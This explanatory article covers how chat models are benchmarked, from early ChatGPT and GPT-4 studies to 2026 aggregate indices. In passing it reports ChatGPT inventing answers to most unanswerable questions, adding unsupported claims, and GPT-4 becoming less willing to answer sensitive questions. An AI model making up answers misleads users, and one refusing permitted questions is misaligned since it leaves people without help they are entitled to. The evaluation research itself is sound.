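# How new chat models are tested for general competence and robustness, from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to the models of 2026

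## What is tested when a new chat model is evaluated?

A chat model is a program that replies to written requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chat models famous. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are later examples.

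Older language software mostly did one job. The makers of a spam filter, for example, can test it by counting how many messages it sorts correctly. A chat model accepts any instruction a user can type, so nobody can list in advance everything it ought to do, and a high score on one task is weak evidence about the others. Researchers therefore give the same model many different kinds of task and judge its overall competence from the results, which is called generalist evaluation. The tasks usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time.

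### From item to score

A test item might read, "Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12. What does she pay?" Mia needs four sets of three at $2 each, so the answer is $8. The evaluator goes through several steps to get from this question to a mark of right or wrong, and at each step makes a choice that can change the score.

The evaluator first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that surrounds every question. It might tell the model to think step by step and to put the final answer on the last line. There is no standard template. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares how four code libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One template ends by telling the model to think step by step, while another specifies only the form of the answer. When Epoch AI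 tried different prompts and sampling settings on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. However, scores varied about as much when it repeated a single implementation, so the wording may have had no effect.

A template can also contain worked examples. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the item. In few-shot prompting, it first gets a few other questions with their answers. The evaluator also chooses the order of these examples, which can affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The model got the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Because the test covered only one small model and five orders, it isn't a good basis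 for expecting a 34-point difference from a frontier model.

A model told to think step by step writes out reasoning such as "12 pens make 4 sets of 3, and 4 times $2 is $8" before it gives its answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and it counts toward the evaluator's limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may produce. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems like the one about Mia's pens. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The shorter limits lowered the score by cutting the model off before it reached an answer.

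Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. More effort usually helps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's paper on that model, reports that its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as effort increased. But in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Effort levels also differ between companies, which makes their models harder to compare. On the business data tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), moving from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points for the GPT-6 and Claude models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash has no extra-high level. A table that shows each model at its best setting can therefore mix differences in ability with differences in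 effort, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) cautions.

Chance also affects a model's answers. At each point in its reply, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable. Answers can still vary, for instance because a provider processes many requests together in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine governments and the European Union for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The evaluator has to decide how many answers to draw for each item and whether to average them, take a majority vote, or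 give credit if any is right. The temperature may matter less, since Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found no significant change in accuracy when they varied it and a related sampling setting for four commercial models on two benchmarks.

The software must then find the answer in the reply. Suppose the model writes, "Mia pays $8, because she needs 4 sets." A program that takes the last number records 4 and marks the item wrong. Verma extracted answers from the same set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K in three ways. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, since it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports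 that simple extraction rules can change the order in which models rank.

Evaluators differ on how to score a reply when no rule can extract an answer from it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts it as wrong, on the grounds that putting the answer in the requested place is partly a matter of following instructions. That is reasonable for a general test of usefulness but less so for a test of arithmetic. The choice can change a score a lot. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 scored 73.8 with one prompting method, and 92.6 after a second model searched its failed replies for a final answer.

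The last step is to grade the extracted answer. Exact match compares its text with the answer key, so "8" passes, while "8.00" and "eight dollars" fail unless the evaluator has programmed the software to treat them as equal. The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. It can recognize "eight dollars" as correct, but it also makes mistakes, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on the score. Evaluators usually check automatic grades by comparing them with human ones. Wang and colleagues, who graded with fixed rules backed by a small language model, had people review 1,280 items, mostly ones from the lowest-scoring runs that the software had marked wrong or could not read. The reviewers agreed with the software on 98.7% of the 1,280 items.

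Software can score multiple-choice questions without a written reply by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. In Verma's test on MMLU, one model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its choice. It scored 21.1%, worse than random guessing, when the software compared the letter probabilities at a point in the reply where the letter did not reliably appear.

The test setup consists of the software, tools, instructions and settings used to run a model. Results can also depend on how the model is accessed. Evaluators often use an API, which lets one program query another, whereas most people use a chat website or an app. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions by both routes to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat websites. They could not confirm that both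 routes led to exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, people who choose a chatbot by its published scores may get less accurate answers on its website than those scores suggest.

### Capability, reliability and robustness

The pen question can test three things about a model. Capability is whether it can solve the problem. Reliability is whether it answers $8 every time someone asks. Robustness is the degree to which it stays correct when the input changes or differs from familiar data, for instance when a user misspells "buys", rephrases the question or asks for 15 pens. A perturbation is a deliberate change of this kind, made to see whether the answer changes as it should.

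Plain accuracy does not separate capability from reliability. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering $8 on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts is correct, written pass@5, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance that all five are correct, written pass^5, is 0.7⁵, or 17%. So the same model looks almost perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure the evaluator reports.

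A score of 70% on a benchmark can come from a model that always fails the same 30% of items, or from one that fails different items in each run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency, points out that an operator can plan around failures only if they stay the same from run to run.

It is also hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a wrong answer may result from a tight token limit or a poorly designed template. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore try different prompts and settings until its performance stops improving. This can tune the prompt to the test, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises tuning on one set of items and reporting the score on another. It counts failure to do so among the most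 common and consequential mistakes.

Researchers use these words differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. Their "consistency" is close to reliability in the narrow sense of repeated success, except that a model that fails an item every time also counts as consistent. Whatever they are called, these properties do not always improve together. Among the 15 models tested, smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but larger ones were generally more robust.

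In a test of competence, robustness concerns whether a model answers ordinary requests correctly, including those from a customer who types badly. In computer security, the word often means resistance to people who try to make a model break its rules. That subject has its own methods, and both the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their work on competence tests.

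### Contamination and saturation

A model can also get an item right because of contamination, meaning that the item or its answer was in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also include similar questions in the data for later training, sometimes on purpose to raise a score. Searching the training data for exact copies is not enough to rule out contamination, since a paraphrase or a translation can reveal the answer just as well.

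The boundary of contamination is blurry. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) includes cases where a new item follows a pattern so common in the training data that a model can bypass the reasoning the item is supposed to test. A newly written question about the price of pens could easily be such an item. There is clearer evidence of outright copying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet had any chat training, on 20 benchmarks. Some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the models' ranking.

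A benchmark can also become saturated without any leak, when models improve until the best ones score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The result, R, gives a saturation index S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. The paper computes the standard error with the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks do not look artificially precise. On a benchmark of 10,000 items with the best model at 95% and the fifth at 94%, R is about 0.3 and S about 0.91, which the paper classes as very high. With the fifth model at 85%, S would fall below 0.01.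 The index alone cannot distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which all the leading models are stuck at the same low score, which the paper calls stagnation.

Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 showed saturation, which was more common among older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks now last only months, and very good ones a year or two.

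Saturated benchmarks are still useful for testing reliability and robustness. Six of the nine benchmarks Wang and colleagues used were old general ones. Frontier models often score near the maximum on these through an API, so any drop on the chat websites was easy to see.

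## What did the first broad tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 find?

When ChatGPT came out, researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text, already had hundreds of datasets for testing such software. Specialized systems had the best scores on most of them. Developers had usually built these systems by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on labeled examples, often thousands of them, from the same dataset as the test items. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, ChatGPT had not been fine-tuned on these datasets. The researchers who tested it in 2023 mostly wanted to know how close it came to the specialized systems. OpenAI has long since replaced the models they tested, so the scores below don't describe its current models.

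### Strong on arithmetic, weak on tagging

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest broad tests in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* The paper first appeared in February, and the figures in its later version come from runs in June. The 20 datasets covered seven categories: reasoning, dialogue, summarization, question answering, sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and named entity recognition. All the tests of ChatGPT were zero-shot. On the reasoning datasets, they also had it write a chain of thought, which they fed back to it before asking for the final answer.

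Arithmetic was the clearest success. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, ChatGPT scored 23.8% when it had to answer at once and 78.9% with a chain of thought. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, reached 59.5% with the same method, and the best earlier result in the comparison was 63.1%. ChatGPT did less well on other kinds of reasoning. In one task, the model has to work out whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people either flips it or leaves it alone. ChatGPT got 65.8% of these right, compared with 97.8% for GPT-3.5.

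Its worst results came in sequence tagging, where a system has to put labels on particular words or phrases in a text. Named entity recognition is a common example. Given "Anna Berg left Siemens for a job in Lisbon", the system should mark Anna Berg as a person, Siemens as an organization and Lisbon as a location, and leave the other words alone. Researchers score the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the real names that it found):

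F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ChatGPT's F1 score was 53.2% on CoNLL03, a standard dataset of tagged news text, compared with 94.6% for the best fine-tuned system. For example, a system that marked five phrases in a text containing ten names, four of them correctly, would have 80% precision, 40% recall and a similar F1 of 53.3%.

Part of that gap may come from the answer key. CoNLL03 has a fourth label, "miscellaneous", on which ChatGPT scored 4.1%. Qin and colleagues show a case in which the model tagged "Bowling" as miscellaneous and was marked wrong, although the choice is defensible. In another, GPT-3.5 tagged "AMERICAN FOOTBALL CONFERENCE", which is an organization, but the key had no label there. A fine-tuned system learns such conventions from its training examples, while ChatGPT was given only a short instruction. But the answer key can't explain the whole gap,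 because ChatGPT also scored only 51.4% on organizations, compared with 91.9% for the fine-tuned system whose scores the paper breaks down by label. ChatGPT also did poorly on entity tagging in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* (Laskar and colleagues, 2023), which collected 255,000 responses on 140 datasets and reported an F1 of 27.03% on that task.

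The automatic scores for summarization were probably misleading. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In the test by Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT averaged 31.0 and the best fine-tuned system 40.5. Length does not seem to explain the gap. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 36.6 words and the human ones 20.0, but when the researchers told ChatGPT to use no more than 25 words, its score fell slightly, to 30.6. Laskar and colleagues also recorded low automatic scores, but when they asked people to compare the summaries, the people preferred ChatGPT's.

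### Twenty-five tasks and an average loss of 25%

*ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023) reported the largest gap between ChatGPT and the specialists. The researchers, from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, chose 25 tasks, many of them matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive. OpenAI did not yet offer an official API for ChatGPT, so the researchers sent prompts through an unofficial one, using up to 20 accounts. They analyzed more than 49,000 responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

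For each task they calculated a loss, the shortfall relative to the best specialized system:

Loss = 100% × (best system − ChatGPT) / best system

On spam detection, for instance, the best system scored 99.4% and ChatGPT 82.7%, so the loss is 16.8%. ChatGPT trailed on all 25 tasks, ten of which are shown in the table. The scores for grammar and arithmetic are plain accuracy. The rest are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

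| Task | Best specialized system | ChatGPT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 92.1% | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 86.4% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Is the comment aggressive? | 74.5% | 69.1% | 7.2% |
| Which dictionary sense does the word have here? | 83.2% | 73.3% | 11.9% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 83.2% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Is the text message spam? | 99.4% | 82.7% | 16.8% |
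| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable | 90.8% | 69.2% | 23.7% |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 76.4% | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| Which emoji fits the tweet? | 32.2% | 18.2% | 43.5% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 52.8% | 25.6% | 51.6% |

Of 300 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying passage, ChatGPT recognized only 76 as unanswerable and made up answers to the rest.

The average loss was 25.5%, which became the study's best-known number, but it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Without the eight tasks about emotion, the average falls to 12.8%. Five of those eight use a single dataset, GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Without just those five, the average is about 16%. GoEmotions is also poorly suited to macro F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Its rarest label occurs only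 six times among the 5,427 test comments, and Kocoń and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them for the main test.

They also found that ChatGPT lost more on harder tasks, with a correlation of 0.46 between difficulty and loss. But they defined difficulty as 100% minus the best system's score, and loss as ChatGPT's gap to that score divided by the score itself, so a low best score raises both. ChatGPT trailed by 14.0 percentage points on emoji prediction and by 14.8 on emotions in Polish opinion texts, yet the losses are 43.5% and 21.8% because the best system scored much lower on emoji. There may still be a real effect, since the gaps in percentage points were also widest on emotion tasks, but 0.46 overstates it.

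The results also depend on which model ChatGPT is compared with. On GSM8K, Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better than the previous best, 78.9% to 63.1%, while Kocoń and colleagues found that it did worse than the best, 71.4% to 83.2%. Both claims are true. The prompts differed, and the versions of ChatGPT probably did too, but the bigger difference is in what each team compared it with. The 63.1% belongs to Codex, an OpenAI model that got worked examples in its prompt and no special training for the benchmark.

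Liu, Liu and colleagues later combined results from many such papers in *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024). They rated ChatGPT better than the best existing methods on eight of the 20 applications in their table, comparable on two and worse on ten. Four of those eight are in information retrieval, and some of the papers behind those four predate ChatGPT and used other language models. This leaves a result close to what Kocoń and colleagues found.

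### Who is right about an emotion?

Most speakers usually agree on the answer to a grammar question. It is less clear whether "You're welcome" expresses gratitude or nothing in particular, and the answer key records only what some annotators thought. A specialized system trained on one group's labels can learn that group's habits. ChatGPT could not, and its habits differed from the annotators'. In one set of tweets, it labeled 83 negative that people had labeled positive, and 27 positive that people had labeled negative.

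Kocoń and colleagues took 100 random disagreements between ChatGPT and the human annotators from each of four datasets. All 400 had counted against ChatGPT. Experts, including a psychologist and a linguist, judged both labels and could accept either, both or neither. They accepted more of the human labels for aggression (68%, compared with 51% of ChatGPT's) and tweet sentiment (69% and 55%). But they accepted more of ChatGPT's labels for emotions in Reddit comments (73%, compared with 61% of the human labels) and for "unhealthy" online conversation (81% and 43%).

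This exercise was small, and the experts belonged to the research project. But on two of the four datasets, ChatGPT lost points for answers that the experts found more acceptable than those in the answer key. The 51.6% loss on Reddit emotions therefore partly reflects how well ChatGPT could predict the labels chosen by a particular group of annotators.

The wording of the prompt made a difference too. One new pattern raised ChatGPT's score on Polish reviews from 44.1% to 58.9%, while the new patterns for text entailment lowered that score from 88.1% to between 75.1% and 81.2%. The team had switched to OpenAI's official API by then, so the wording may not be the only cause. (Separate robustness studies in 2023 found ChatGPT sturdier against altered text than earlier models, though far from immune.)

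### Languages, pictures and reasoning

In the same month as Qin and colleagues, a Hong Kong group tried to cover abilities that single-task tests had left out. In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) used 21 datasets for eight kinds of task and added a new dataset they had made for work with images. In zero-shot tests, ChatGPT beat other language models on most tasks and fine-tuned systems on some.

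ChatGPT could handle only text at the time, but it could produce a simple picture by writing code for another program to draw it. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, it was better at understanding text than at writing it. The survey *GPTEval* (2023) cites a multilingual study in which ChatGPT did better with English instructions even when the task was in another language.

Bang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten categories of reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 64.33%, so they called it an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction, where the conclusion follows from stated premises, than at induction, where the model has to find a general rule from examples. The average depends on which categories the researchers picked, so the differences between categories are more informative than the average itself.

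They also examined hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. ChatGPT tended to add claims that the given text didn't support, drawing on its training data because it had no outside source to consult. Because ChatGPT is conversational, they also tested whether a user could improve its work by asking for revisions. Revisions raised a ROUGE score for summaries by 8% and a translation score by 2%. Most benchmark tests that year scored only the first reply.

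### What had the models already seen?

None of the testers could rule out that ChatGPT had trained on their test data, because OpenAI did not disclose its training text and most of the test datasets had been on the public web for years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise withholds the model's size, training method and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

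Kocoń and colleagues tried to estimate the exposure by hand. They rated most of their datasets as highly likely to have been in the training data, and found that ChatGPT tended to trail the best systems by less on those. They also asked ChatGPT which datasets it had trained on, but this is poor evidence because a model has no reliable record of its training. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that ChatGPT had probably not trained on most of the datasets, because it scored below the best systems on all of them. But lower scores don't show this, since a model can train on a test set that appears in web text and still do worse on it than a system built for the task.

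One of their datasets, a set of Polish texts with emotion labels, had not yet been published, so its answers could not have leaked into ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT's loss there was 21.8%, smaller than on any of their other emotion tasks. So a lack of leaked answers does not by itself produce a large loss, although this dataset had only 11 labels and GoEmotions has 28. But Liu and colleagues describe work by Li and Flanigan, who found that on classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, language models rarely did significantly better than a program that always gives the most common answer. If that holds generally, some of ChatGPT's respectable scores on old public datasets came from having seen those datasets in training.

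### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

OpenAI presented GPT-4 largely through exams written for people. The headline result came from a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates must pass to practice. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile of test takers, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5. It also did well on many school and university entrance exams. However, it ranked below the 5th percentile on programming contest problems and scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students. Random guessing would earn the same AMC 10 score on average, since the contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points per correct answer.

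*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), by Eric Martínez, disputed the claim that GPT-4 wrote better legal answers than nine out of ten candidates. Martínez traced that percentile to figures for people who sat the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and repeat takers score well below the rest. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and at about the 48th overall and the 15th on essays among only those who passed. The drop was largest on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's actual work. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice part of the score but criticized how the essays had been graded. GPT-4's reported score of 298 is still a passing score in every state that uses the exam.

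Kocoń and colleagues independently compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT on only five of their tasks, because OpenAI limited them to 25 prompts every three hours. GPT-4 did better on the three tasks about meaning. On one of these, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 91.6% to ChatGPT's 81.7%. It did slightly worse on the two tasks about emotion and sentiment, scoring 23.1% to ChatGPT's 25.6% on the one that uses Reddit comments. Those lower scores would be less surprising if the labels mostly record one group's habits rather than measure an ability that grows with general competence.

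Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) made a far bolder claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, suggesting that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. They worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and had early access to a text-only version of the model. They ran some benchmarks, but their main evidence was a long series of tasks they had invented. They asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming lines that there are infinitely many prime numbers, to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams, and to describe a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

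Testing GPT-4 on new requests made sense because the model may have read every public benchmark but was unlikely to have memorized answers to requests nobody had made before. One sound answer is also enough to show that a model *can* do something. But readers of such a paper see only selected examples. They don't learn how many prompts the team tried or how often the model would fail at similar requests, whereas a scored sample of a thousand items gives a failure rate. Bubeck and colleagues conceded that their method was informal and somewhat subjective. Outside researchers also couldn't repeat it exactly, because the public version of GPT-4 had gone through further training.

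### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many users were complaining that GPT-4 had gotten worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm it in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the most striking test, which asked whether a given number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

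Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied within days that every number in the test was prime. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%, though neither could recognize a prime. When they tried composite numbers (ones that are not prime), they found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. On their account, GPT-4 had never been able to identify primes, and its score collapsed because its default answer had changed.

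The reply explains most of the fall but perhaps not all of it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, about the same as the June version. The March version did much better, so it seems to have had some real skill, at least when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The researchers attributed part of the decline to the June version responding less to that instruction.

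A similar problem affected their test of programming, which counted a reply as a success only if it ran exactly as written. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to add formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but prevent it from running. Liu and colleagues mention these formatting mistakes, and also that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. They then conclude that ChatGPT's performance "degrades with time". The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI changed the models' behavior without warning, and that software that relied on the old behavior could break.

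Ordinary benchmarks can also hide a model's lean toward one answer if their answer keys are lopsided. Qin and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. ChatGPT was right on 92.5% of the items where the answer was "yes" and 78.6% of those where it was "no". GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 70.6% and 90.8%. ChatGPT scored higher overall, 85.9% to 80.1%, but would have scored clearly lower than GPT-3.5 on a test made up only of "no" items.

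### Which verdicts have lasted?

The early findings on arithmetic no longer hold for newer models. In the test by Kocoń and colleagues, the best system scored 83.2% on GSM8K. The small open model Qwen3-8B now scores about ten points higher, with no preparation for the benchmark beyond whatever its general training contained. Results on programming contests have also improved. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, ranked at the 89th percentile on the kind of contest problems where GPT-4 had been below the 5th. "Unreliable reasoner" was a fair description of ChatGPT in February 2023, but the figures behind it are not evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens before replying.

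The gap between languages has lasted longer. *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers six kinds of task in 20 languages of Indonesia, found that models were still visibly weaker in the smaller languages than in Indonesian. Models built for the region did not clearly outperform general multilingual ones. Scores also changed when the text switched to a formal register, especially one rarely used on social media, such as high-level polite Javanese.

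The low scores on emotion and tagging are harder to interpret, because a better model will not necessarily score higher. If it labels a comment more accurately than the original annotators did, its answer is marked wrong. Correct answers can also be marked wrong when the answer key is out of date. Laskar and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score on one dataset rose from 68% to 71.1% after they corrected outdated answers in the key.

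## How is general competence measured now, and what do overall scores hide?

In 2023, researchers mostly compared ChatGPT with the best specialized system for each task. By 2026, frontier models mainly compete with each other, and people choosing one want to know which is best overall. Several organizations therefore run many benchmarks and combine the results into one number. Two well-known examples are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from a statistical model.

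### An average with chosen weights

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0 of the firm's index, which combines nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25% each. In six of the nine, the model can use software tools. The "runs" column shows how many times the model attempts each item.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model works on | Items | Runs | Weight |
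|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects that end in files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 3 | 10% |
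| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The evaluations in the index have different scoring rules, so a score of 65 does not mean that a model completed 65% of the tasks. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs to calculate Elo ratings, like those used in chess. GDP.pdf gives credit only for an answer that meets every requirement on a list. AutomationBench-AA adapts a benchmark by the software company Zapier in which each task simulates a small company with customer records and inboxes. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a model is scored only on the data it leaves behind, not on its written reply.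 Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a guardrail.

The weights are a judgment about what matters. No measurement could show that coding deserves exactly as much weight as science. When two models have different strengths, a small change in the weights can reverse their order, as with these two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 50 |
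| Coding | 50 | 70 |
| Science | 50 | 60 |
| General | 72 | 48 |
| Index with equal weights | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Index with 28% on coding and 22% on general | 57.3 | 57.7 |

Model A leads by one point when each category counts for 25%, but moving three percentage points of weight from the general category to coding puts Model B ahead. Few people would object to either set of weights.

Some of the evaluations are also small. If a model could solve half of all CritPt-style physics problems, its score on a random 40 of them would have a standard error of up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points. At a weight of 10%, that is 0.8 points on the index. Running each problem five times reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which 40 problems are in the test. The gap between two models' scores is less uncertain than either score alone, since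 both models answer the same problems.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November 2026 with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nearly all of the index concerns English text. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately, so doing much worse in Javanese than in English doesn't lower a model's score.

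### Estimating ability and difficulty together

An average is only fair if every model has taken the same tests. Nobody runs old models on every new benchmark, and new models would score close to 100% on many old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offered a way around this, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets one capability value C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

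score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty, and 0% as capability falls below it.

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 1, and Easy's difficulty is set at 0. Model X has taken only Easy and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model Y has taken only Hard and also scored 50%. These two results don't show which model is better. But model Z has taken both, scoring 88% on Easy and 12% on Hard. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12, Z's capability must be 2 units above Easy's difficulty and 2 below Hard's. Hard's difficulty is therefore 4, and so is Y's capability. Y is rated far above X, although they scored the same on different tests. The formula predicts that Y would score 98% on Easy.

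Real scores never fit so neatly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and looked for the values that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper slope makes close rivals easier to tell apart, but models also pass through the benchmark's useful range sooner.

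Epoch set the scale for these scores by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between models are informative. Since November 2026, Epoch has used a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, had given both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 a score of 169 and Fable 5.1 a score of 166, so a three-point gap was fairly reliable in this case. However, these probabilities assume that the formula is right, and in particular that one number can describe what a model can do.

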